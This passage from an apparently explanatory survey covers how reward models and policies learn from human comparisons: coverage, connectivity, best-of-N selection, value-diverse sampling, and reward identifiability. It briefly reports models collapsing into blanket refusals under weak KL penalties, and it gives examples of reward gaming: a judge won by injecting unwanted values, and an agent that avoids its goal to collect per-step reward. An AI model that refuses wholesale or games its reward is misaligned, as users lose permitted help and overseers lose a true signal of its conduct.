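| 0.000001 | 0.0002% | 50 million |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

Poor coverage multiplies the number of labels needed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that learns only from comparisons of the initial policy's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of labels at least proportional to $\kappa/\delta^2$ to reach an error of $\delta$. Here $\kappa$ grows as the initial policy's coverage of the features of the target policy's answers gets worse. For the same error, ten times worse coverage means ten times as many labels.

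Coverage is rarely zero when a language model writes the answers, but an answer with a probability of one in a trillion has effectively none. A filter that removes some kind of answer before labeling leaves that kind with zero coverage.

With zero coverage of C, estimating its reward from the data requires an assumption about how rewards generalize. Suppose B contains two factual errors, A contains one and C contains none. If each error lowers the reward by the same amount, the comparisons of A and B imply that this amount is 1.39, so C should beat A 80% of the time. But this prediction may be badly wrong if C has no errors because it refuses to answer the question, and more comparisons of A and B would never reveal the mistake.

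Song and colleagues ran two simulations with 10,000 comparisons each. In the first, 100 answers shared 16 features, the reward was a weighted sum of those features, and the comparisons involved only the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely during training, while the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely. In the second, 500 answers had no shared features, and the comparisons involved half of them. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the data, but it had no information about which of them were good. Since both simulations used the same number of labels, the difference came from what the comparisons implied about unseen answers.

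### Comparisons that link all the answers

Even if every answer appears in some comparison, the comparisons may be badly arranged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call the connectivity degree,

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{Q}(f-g)}.$$

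Here $f$ and $g$ are two candidate rewards, $\Delta f$ is the difference in $f$ between the two answers in a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of answers on which the reward will be used. The denominator measures how much the candidates disagree on answers from $Q$, and the numerator measures how much of that disagreement shows up in the comparisons. If two candidates disagree on answers from $Q$ but agree on every compared pair, $\lambda$ is zero and the comparisons do not identify the reward.

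For answers without shared features, $\lambda$ depends on the graph that joins each pair of compared answers. With ten answers that matter equally, $\lambda$ is about 2.2 if people compare every pair equally often. If the answers form a chain and people compare only neighbors, it is about 0.11, because small errors add up along the chain. If one link in the chain is missing, it is zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in reward differences that is proportional to $1/\lambda$, times a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. More labels can therefore offset the chain's small $\lambda$, but they can't help when a link is missing, because the bound is then infinite.

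The other quantity in their theory is the margin, the gap in reward between two answers. When the margin is large, the fitted reward can be quite inaccurate and still rank the pair correctly. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, using labels from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
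|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, which fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish much. SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The datasets also differ in what their annotators were looking for, which the connectivity degree does not measure.

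### Choosing the best of N answers to label

Developers often try to get more out of each label by sampling N answers and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N increases margins but reduces connectivity.

The effect on margins is easiest to see when the losing answer is a separate random draw. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$. The best of N draws is $y$ with probability close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$ times its ordinary probability, as long as each single answer is rare. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the logarithm of this ratio, so the learned reward is about

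$$(N-1)\ln F(y)$$

plus a constant. Between answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the margin is 0.41 with N = 2 and 6.1 with N = 16. The learned reward ranks answers correctly, but the gaps between them depend on N and on the model that wrote them, not on how much better people think one answer is than another.

The comparisons also concentrate on fewer pairs as N grows. Almost every comparison with a random answer then includes the best one, so the graph approaches a star, in which all the answers are still linked, but only through the best. If the losing answer comes from a separate worst-of-N draw, the graph approaches a single link between the best and worst answers, and the data provide hardly any information about the answers in between.

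In simulations, a large N worked better with few labels and a small N with many. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, large N again helped when labels were scarce. There, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 worked as well as 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers. However, small N never did better than large N on these prompts. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that intermediate comparisons matter less when the test pairs are not spread evenly over all answers. A pretrained model's features also seem likely to make up for some of the missing comparisons.

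They also varied which answers were available for comparison. On SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring answers before selection improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Their explanation is that mediocre answers widen the margin between harmful and acceptable answers, which is the distinction the test pairs measure.

### Labels from the latest policy

The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to collect new comparisons on answers from the policy being trained. Kim and colleagues analyze a simple version. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, somebody labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new labels, keeping the original reference policy. If the new policy is closer to the target than the old one, its answers cover the target's answers better, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

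Their central bound has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{c\,\kappa(r_k)}{n},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after round $k$, $n$ is the number of labels per round, and $\kappa(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient at distance $r$. Suppose $\kappa(r) = e^{2r}$, which Kim and colleagues give as a worst case, and count labels in units that make $c$ equal to 1. A policy that starts at distance 3 has a coefficient of about 403. With 100 labels per round, the bound on the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. By the same formula, 500 labels on the initial policy's answers give a bound of 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 31,500.

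This works only if each batch is large enough. With 40 labels per round, the first bound is 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so further rounds of that size bring no guaranteed improvement. In general, each batch needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the initial coverage coefficient. Sampling from the latest policy therefore still requires enough labels to make up for poor initial coverage, but it avoids having to make up for it again with each gain in precision.

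Kim and colleagues also describe a method in which the number of labels needed depends on the number of features instead of the coverage coefficient. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of answers, chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty about any answer. Two rounds are then enough. However, choosing that set means solving an optimization problem over the possible answers to every prompt, which is hard to imagine doing for free text.

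All these results assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the labels come from a judge with different preferences, the policy converges to what the judge prefers.

In their experiments, reward models supplied the labels. On general chat, three rounds of sampling from the latest policy gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.3% for three passes over a fixed dataset. On summaries, performance kept rising over five rounds, but it leveled off after one pass when training used only the first round's data. The policies trained on new answers also received new labels in every round, so better coverage, more labels, or both could explain the gains. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues better separates these explanations because it compared rounds with equal amounts of data.

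Tien and colleagues added only ten trajectories per round, so the batch-size condition might also help explain why new comparisons did not fix their robots' behavior. But their method differs from the one in the theorem, and nobody has tested whether larger batches would have worked.

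## Many annotators, similar responses

Collecting labels on a policy's latest answers improves coverage only if those answers differ in ways that people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a language model offers four secular replies, believers and nonbelievers can only pick the best-worded one, and the dataset won't show that they wanted different things.

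Suppose person $i$'s reward for a reply $y$ is

$$r_i(y) = q(y) + v_i\, t(y),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the writing, $t$ is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and $v_i$ is how much this person values religion in a reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that they choose A over B are

$$q(A) - q(B) + v_i\,\big[t(A) - t(B)\big].$$

When both replies are secular, the bracket is zero and $v_i$ has no effect on the choice. Recruiting a million more people, however varied, would add a million unknown values of $v_i$ and no evidence about any of them.

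### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to compare people's preferences with what models tend to write. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help in talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The same model wrote the other three to express different values, and the team selected and labeled those three by hand.

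For 70% of the prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. A response at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced response scored 0.5, and a response at the traditional or survival end scored 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average score of the responses they chose.

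People's scores centered on "balanced" and varied widely within every country. The countries themselves hardly differed, perhaps because the prompts were so ordinary.

The language models were much more alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o judge each answer against the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that favored secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, so they could write such answers but rarely did in English. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models also gave similar answers to other open-ended questions, while people disagreed widely about which answer was better.

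The 41% doesn't mean that the models fail everyone else. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an American's score on one dimension rests on only about three choices. Someone who chose at random among the other responses three times would come out on the traditional side 37% of the time. A model's score varies less because it averages over many more prompts. A population choosing at random would also have scores centered on "balanced", so part of the human variation may be noise. A stronger test would check whether each person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half. A pilot study provides some supporting evidence, because the same two dimensions stood out when about 200 people per country wrote the responses they would have liked.

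### Three sets of responses to the same prompts

The next experiment used the PRISM conversations, whose annotators are unusually varied. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*, participants first wrote down how they wanted AI to behave, then wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The responses were independent samples from 21 models from 2023, which are older than the 21 models in the survey.

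Zhang and colleagues kept about 6,000 of PRISM's opening prompts and varied only the responses, making three versions of the dataset. The first used PRISM's original responses, and the second used independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct alone. The third used negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one type of response makes another of the same type less likely. For this version, they asked Llama for four responses at once "that represent diverse values", so that each response could depend on the ones already written.

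Independent samples lack this connection. On the survey prompts, a set of four contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, averaged over the models. If every response had the same chance $q$ of being traditional, then

$$1 - (1-q)^4 = 0.15,$$

which makes $q$ about 4%. Raising coverage to 60% would take sets of 23 independent responses. With negatively correlated sampling, sets of four reached 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

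One of the survey prompts is "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent samples from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked nearly the same question. When asked for responses reflecting diverse values, GPT-4o wrote one about the need for human connection, one that steered the user back to the task, one that suggested working for five minutes, and one in favor of slowing down.

In the training experiment, a GPT-4o judge replaced PRISM's participants and always chose the response that best expressed a given value. This favors learning because every label reflects the same preference. If training cannot recover that preference, recruiting more people who share it is unlikely to help.

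The team trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The same judge then compared their answers with those of the original models, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows the results for DPO, with the smaller model first.

| Value to learn | Samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
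| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |

The models also learned little about secular-rational values from ordinary samples, because most of those samples already expressed them. When all four responses share a value, or none of them has it, the judge can't use that value to choose between them. The original models were also already fairly secular, which left less room for improvement.

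Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gave similar results. Across these two methods and DPO, win rates for traditional and survival values were 53–65% with samples from 21 models and 70–88% with negatively correlated samples. Showing the model ten chosen responses in its prompt worked less reliably. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was 43% with negatively correlated examples and 49% with examples from 21 models. This is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' claim that negatively correlated sampling improved every method on every value.

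The GRPO result gives some evidence on whether labeling the latest policy's answers helps, because the judge scored new answers from the policy throughout training. GRPO still reached only 49–62% on traditional and survival values when it started from one-model samples. The KL penalty may be part of the reason. With weak penalties, models trained on ordinary samples tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The team often used stronger penalties for these models to prevent this, which also limited how much they could learn.

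Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what ten times as many ordinary samples would achieve. At 15% coverage, four times as many ordinary sets would include as many with a traditional response as negatively correlated sampling provides. But the rare traditional responses probably cluster on prompts that invite them, such as questions about religion, in which case the extra sets would leave most other prompts uncovered. Having ten times as many people judge the same responses would not add any traditional responses.

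### Variety by instruction

The same judge labeled the data and scored the trained models. On a small set of PRISM comparisons, it agreed with human labels 86% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. The judge's errors hardly weaken the negative result, since training on ordinary samples mostly failed to recover even the judge's own preference.

The positive result is less certain. The judge compared answers only on how strongly they expressed a value, so a model could win by bringing up faith and family even when the user wanted neither. The judge's definition of survival values also includes an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, which someone who cares about job security may not share. The 82% win rate for traditional values is therefore not evidence that people with those values would like the trained model.

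Two dimensions are also a small part of what people value. Zhang and colleagues argue that a dataset that can't teach a model even these broad, well-known differences is unlikely to teach it subtler ones. They acknowledge that success on these two dimensions doesn't imply success on others. The instruction doesn't specify what counts as diverse, so annotators' choices can't reveal preferences about qualities the model doesn't vary. Asking people to write the response they want, as in the pilot study, can reveal options that no model offers, but it takes far more effort than choosing among four responses.

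Deliberate variety may also produce responses that few people want. In the survey, participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. The three varied responses therefore averaged only about 13% of American choices each. People reject unpopular responses, so the reward model learns to score them low and isn't misled. But when most people make the same choice, each comparison provides little information, so labelling these responses teaches the reward model little. Still, even Americans preferred one of the varied responses 39% of the time, so these responses weren't unpopular with everyone.

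### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a large dataset of human choices. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators choose among three deliberately different responses and one default answer. In later turns, all four responses are deliberately different.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
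| Annotators | 1,500 in 75 countries | 3,603 in 5 countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | none | 2,582 |
| Source of responses | 21 models, sampled independently | one model, mostly asked for diverse values |

PRISM covers many more countries, while Community Alignment deliberately varies the responses. Its shared prompts also show whether people disagree about the same four responses, which PRISM can't show because each participant wrote their own prompts. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons, which may help establish what the choice was about.

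The annotators are still not a representative sample. They all needed some English to follow the instructions, and 69% of those in India were men. A subset of 2,215 people roughly matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that annotators mark only their favorite of the four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown.

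Because each person made many choices, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) could estimate individual preferences for 2,387 of the annotators, using 15 features of the responses. It is less clear how much individual estimates improve a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on all of PRISM's preferences pooled and another that also learned how each participant differed. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned for a blind comparison of these two models, an untuned model and a model given a description of the user in its prompt. Judging by the first response, they chose the personalized model 32% of the time, the pooled model 28%, the untuned model 22% and the prompted model 18%.

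Ordinary samples had therefore taught the models something about what people have in common, although part of the improvement came from longer answers. Personalization may have added only a small advantage because people mostly want the same things, because 19 comparisons per person are too few, or because PRISM's responses rarely differed in the ways that divide people. Repeating the experiment with Community Alignment would help separate these explanations.

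Asking for diverse values does not make responses differ in every respect. To study how often people prefer responses that agree with them, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response sided with the user. The two responses received the same grade in 70% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in HH-RLHF. Among the remaining pairs, people preferred the more agreeable response 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other two datasets. Community Alignment's annotators thus showed a weaker preference for agreement, but a smaller share of their pairs allowed them to show one.

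## Unlimited comparisons of trajectories

Deliberately varied responses fill gaps in a dataset. In the limiting case, no gaps remain because people have compared every pair of possible behaviors an unlimited number of times. For single answers to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry model then identifies the reward up to harmless shifts. The reward is harder to identify for an agent that acts over many steps, because people usually judge a stretch of behavior as a whole, and many different rewards for the single steps can add up to the same total.

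Researchers describe such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on $s$ and $a$, and together they make up the dynamics of the environment. Each move earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is

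$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

### Rewards that no amount of data separates

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function $f$ of the reward. Its output is everything that unlimited data would reveal, such as an expert's policy or the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another. If two rewards have the same output, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

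The purpose of learning the reward is a function too. Call it $g$. It might give the optimal policy, for example. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The same data can therefore be sufficient for one purpose and useless for another.

One common kind of ambiguity is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward to

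$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a robot can go straight to a goal for a reward of 8, or go to a waypoint for a reward of 0 and then to the goal for 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the detour has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and is the better choice. Now set $\Phi$ to 10 at the waypoint and zero elsewhere.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to goal | 8 | 8 |
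| Start to waypoint | 0 | 9 |
| Waypoint to goal | 10 | 0 |
| Return of the detour | 9 | 9 |

The shaped reward is given for reaching the waypoint instead of the goal, but both returns are unchanged. In general, each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, so shaping changes the return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

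### Learning from demonstrations

A program can also infer what people want by watching them act instead of asking them for comparisons, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long done much the same thing and call it dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of the two are the same model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes what may be the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Even so, the paper lists the identification problem among the basic challenges still facing both fields.

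How much demonstrations reveal about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. An expert who always takes the detour shows only that it is worth more than 8, and would behave the same way if it were worth 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by an expert who uses all the optimal actions cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. The demonstrations also put almost no constraint on the reward in states the expert never visits.

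A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the best expected return available after taking it and $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is. With $\beta = 1$, the person takes the detour 73% of the time, from which we can infer that the detour's $Q$ is higher by exactly 1. The inferred reward can still differ from the true one by potential shaping or by redistribution, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action but keeps their average the same. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in that environment.

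### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Skalse and colleagues were the first to work out exactly what trajectory comparisons cannot determine about the objective. The table lists their results beside those for demonstrations, ignoring transitions that cannot happen.

| Unlimited data | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | All that make the same actions optimal where the expert goes |
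| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | The true reward, with any potential shaping or redistribution |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least every positive multiple of the true reward, and in some environments any reward that puts single moves in the same order and leaves zeros at zero |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | The true reward, with any potential shaping that is equal at all starting states |
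| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments of every length | The true reward only |

Bradley-Terry comparisons do so well because choice frequencies reveal strength of preference. Under that model, the log-odds of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B are

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta\,\big[G(A) - G(B)\big].$$

Unlimited comparisons determine the left-hand side exactly. If $\beta$ is known, we can pick one trajectory as a reference and calculate how much better or worse every other trajectory is, which recovers all returns up to a single constant. That constant shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. If $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined, but this doesn't change any ranking. The learned reward therefore ranks all policies correctly, even in an environment with random outcomes.

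When the assumptions of this result hold, collecting more comparisons eventually corrects a wrong reward. The result for fragments is even stronger, but it depends on asking people unusual questions. A person would have to compare a single move with an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the log-odds give the reward of the move.

Removing the noise makes the data less informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk. If it takes the risk, it wins half the time and otherwise loses, for a reward of −10. If the reward for winning is 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the reward is 9, the risk is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. An evaluator who never makes mistakes prefers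 winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons of these outcomes cannot show whether the agent should take the risk.

An evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ distinguishes the two cases, but only through rare mistakes. The evaluator picks safety over a win once in about 60,000 comparisons if a win has reward 11, and once in about 8,100 if it has reward 9. Telling these rates apart reliably takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons. If every reward were a tenth as large, the evaluator would pick the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and about 1,400 comparisons would be enough.

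It would be much quicker to ask the evaluator to compare the gamble itself, an even chance of winning or losing, with playing safe. One noiseless answer is enough to tell which they prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of such gambles identify all returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. This assumes that people judge a gamble by its average return, but people are often averse to risk.

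The positive result for noisy comparisons also requires the noise to have the right form. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how strong a preference is. For example, if evaluators err equally often on every pair, their choice rates show only which trajectory is better, as in the noiseless case. Evaluators must also see everything in the trajectory that affects its return.

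### Five steps or ten

Evaluators rarely compare whole trajectories. In robotics they usually watch two short clips of equal length, and Knox and colleagues describe a serious ambiguity that this creates. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 5 steps or in 10, every step earns the same reward, and there is no discounting.

| Reward per step | Return of the 5-step route | Return of the 10-step route | Better route |
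|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −10 | 5 steps |
| +1 | 5 | 10 | 10 steps |

Suppose people compare three-step clips taken before the agent reaches the goal. Every clip has a return of −3 if the reward is −1 per step, or 3 if it is +1 per step. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% choice rate in both cases, so these comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards. More generally, adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $3c$ to both clips' returns and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would therefore not help. Mistaking −1 for +1 matters a great deal, because an agent that earns +1 per step does best by never reaching the goal.

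The positive result of Skalse and colleagues requires comparisons of whole trajectories, so it does not apply here. If people compared the two complete routes, they would choose the short one 99.3% of the time with a reward of −1 per step and 0.7% of the time with +1. A handful of comparisons would then be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

In a task that never ends, the constant does no harm. With discounting, adding $c$ to every reward is the same as potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. But $\Phi$ must be zero where a task ends, so the equivalence fails when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. Researchers often give all episodes the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect they do so partly because of this problem. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the standard method did extremely badly without a workaround, with both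 simulated and human labels.

They also question whether people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Imagine one clip in which a car speeds toward a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, yet most people would prefer it. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When moves have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

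$$V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V$ is the best return still available from a state. At −1 per step, a step toward the goal has a regret of 0. A step away from it has a regret of 2, one for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it. People who judge by regret therefore prefer the step toward the goal, although both steps earn −1.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the optimal policies, with or without noise. They also collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted those choices better than the standard model did and led to better policies. So human labels of equal-length clips may contain the direction of the goal after all, and a program that assumes the standard model may infer it incorrectly. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize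 the best behavior when they see it, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder.

Chatbot training mostly avoids these difficulties by treating a whole answer as a single step. But comparisons of single steps give no information about the discount factor, which would matter if developers used the learned reward to plan over many steps.

### The same reward in a new environment

Rewards that agree in one environment can disagree completely in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to move right, it ends up one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. Watching an agent act on this grid cannot distinguish the following two rewards.

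| Move that actually happens | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since $(3+0+0)/3 = (-3+3+3)/3$. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The demonstrator therefore behaves the same way under either reward. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, an agent trained on X would go right and an agent trained on Y would go left.

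Demonstrations cannot guarantee that a small change in the dynamics does little damage. Skalse and Abate prove that, however slightly the new dynamics differ, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders in the new environment.

Trajectory comparisons are better in this respect, because people see which move happened. Someone's choice between a straight move right and a diagonal one reveals whether X or Y is correct. Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, which is harmless under any dynamics. The learned reward should therefore carry over to a new environment with the same discount factor, as long as everything that can happen there could also happen in the old one. If a robot learns its reward in a building without stairs, for example, the comparisons contain no evidence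 about falling down stairs.

A change in the discount factor can make potential shaping harmful. In the waypoint example, the detour is worth 9 under both the original and the shaped reward when $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\gamma$ drops to 0.5, the detour is worth only 5 under the original reward, so the robot should go straight to the goal, which is worth 8. Under the shaped reward, the detour is still worth 9 because the robot collects that reward on the first move. In general, changing the discount factor from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$ makes the detour's values under the two rewards differ by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the potential at the waypoint. A tiny change in $\gamma$ can therefore have a large effect if $\Phi$ is large in magnitude. With $\Phi = -100$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.89 makes the direct route look better under the shaped reward, although the detour is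 worth 8.9 under the original reward.

### Inferring values and irrationality together

All the results so far assume that we know how people's choices depend on their rewards. It would be better to learn this from the data as well, since people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot infer both people's rewards and how their choices depend on them from behavior alone.

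Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns the reward into behavior. Only the behavior is visible. Any behavior is compatible with any reward, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behavior. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, have no preference and take tea out of habit, or prefer coffee and always choose the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann assume complete knowledge of the person's behavior, so further observation would add nothing.

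The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. The probability of a choice depends on $\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]$, which stays the same if the signs of both $\beta$ and $G$ are reversed. Comparisons therefore cannot show that people tend to choose what they prefer, so the model assumes they do by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. The explanation "this person does exactly this, whatever the reward" contains little else, so no explanation can be much simpler. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so a person's true values and their exact opposite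 are also about equally simple.

They also argue that a sensible explanation is much more complex, because it must specify every bias and its strength. This part of the argument is informal. The comparison of program lengths also depends on the programming language, although the conclusion should hold for any language that can express these operations briefly.

The most extreme alternatives are easy to dismiss. Nobody seriously doubts that people usually prefer what they choose, and this assumption rules out the complete reversal. Ordinary biases are harder to handle. In an experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. Their offers don't show what they would have paid without the digits' influence, so somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions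 normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will determine the rest. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests they already share some of these assumptions.

### Models of behavior that are almost right

If assumptions are unavoidable, it matters how accurate they must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan gave conditions under which a small error in the model of the human causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this work measures error by the numerical distance between two rewards. A reward whose values are all close to zero is numerically close to its exact opposite, yet the two favor opposite behavior. They instead use a distance based on how rewards rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings agree, 1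 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

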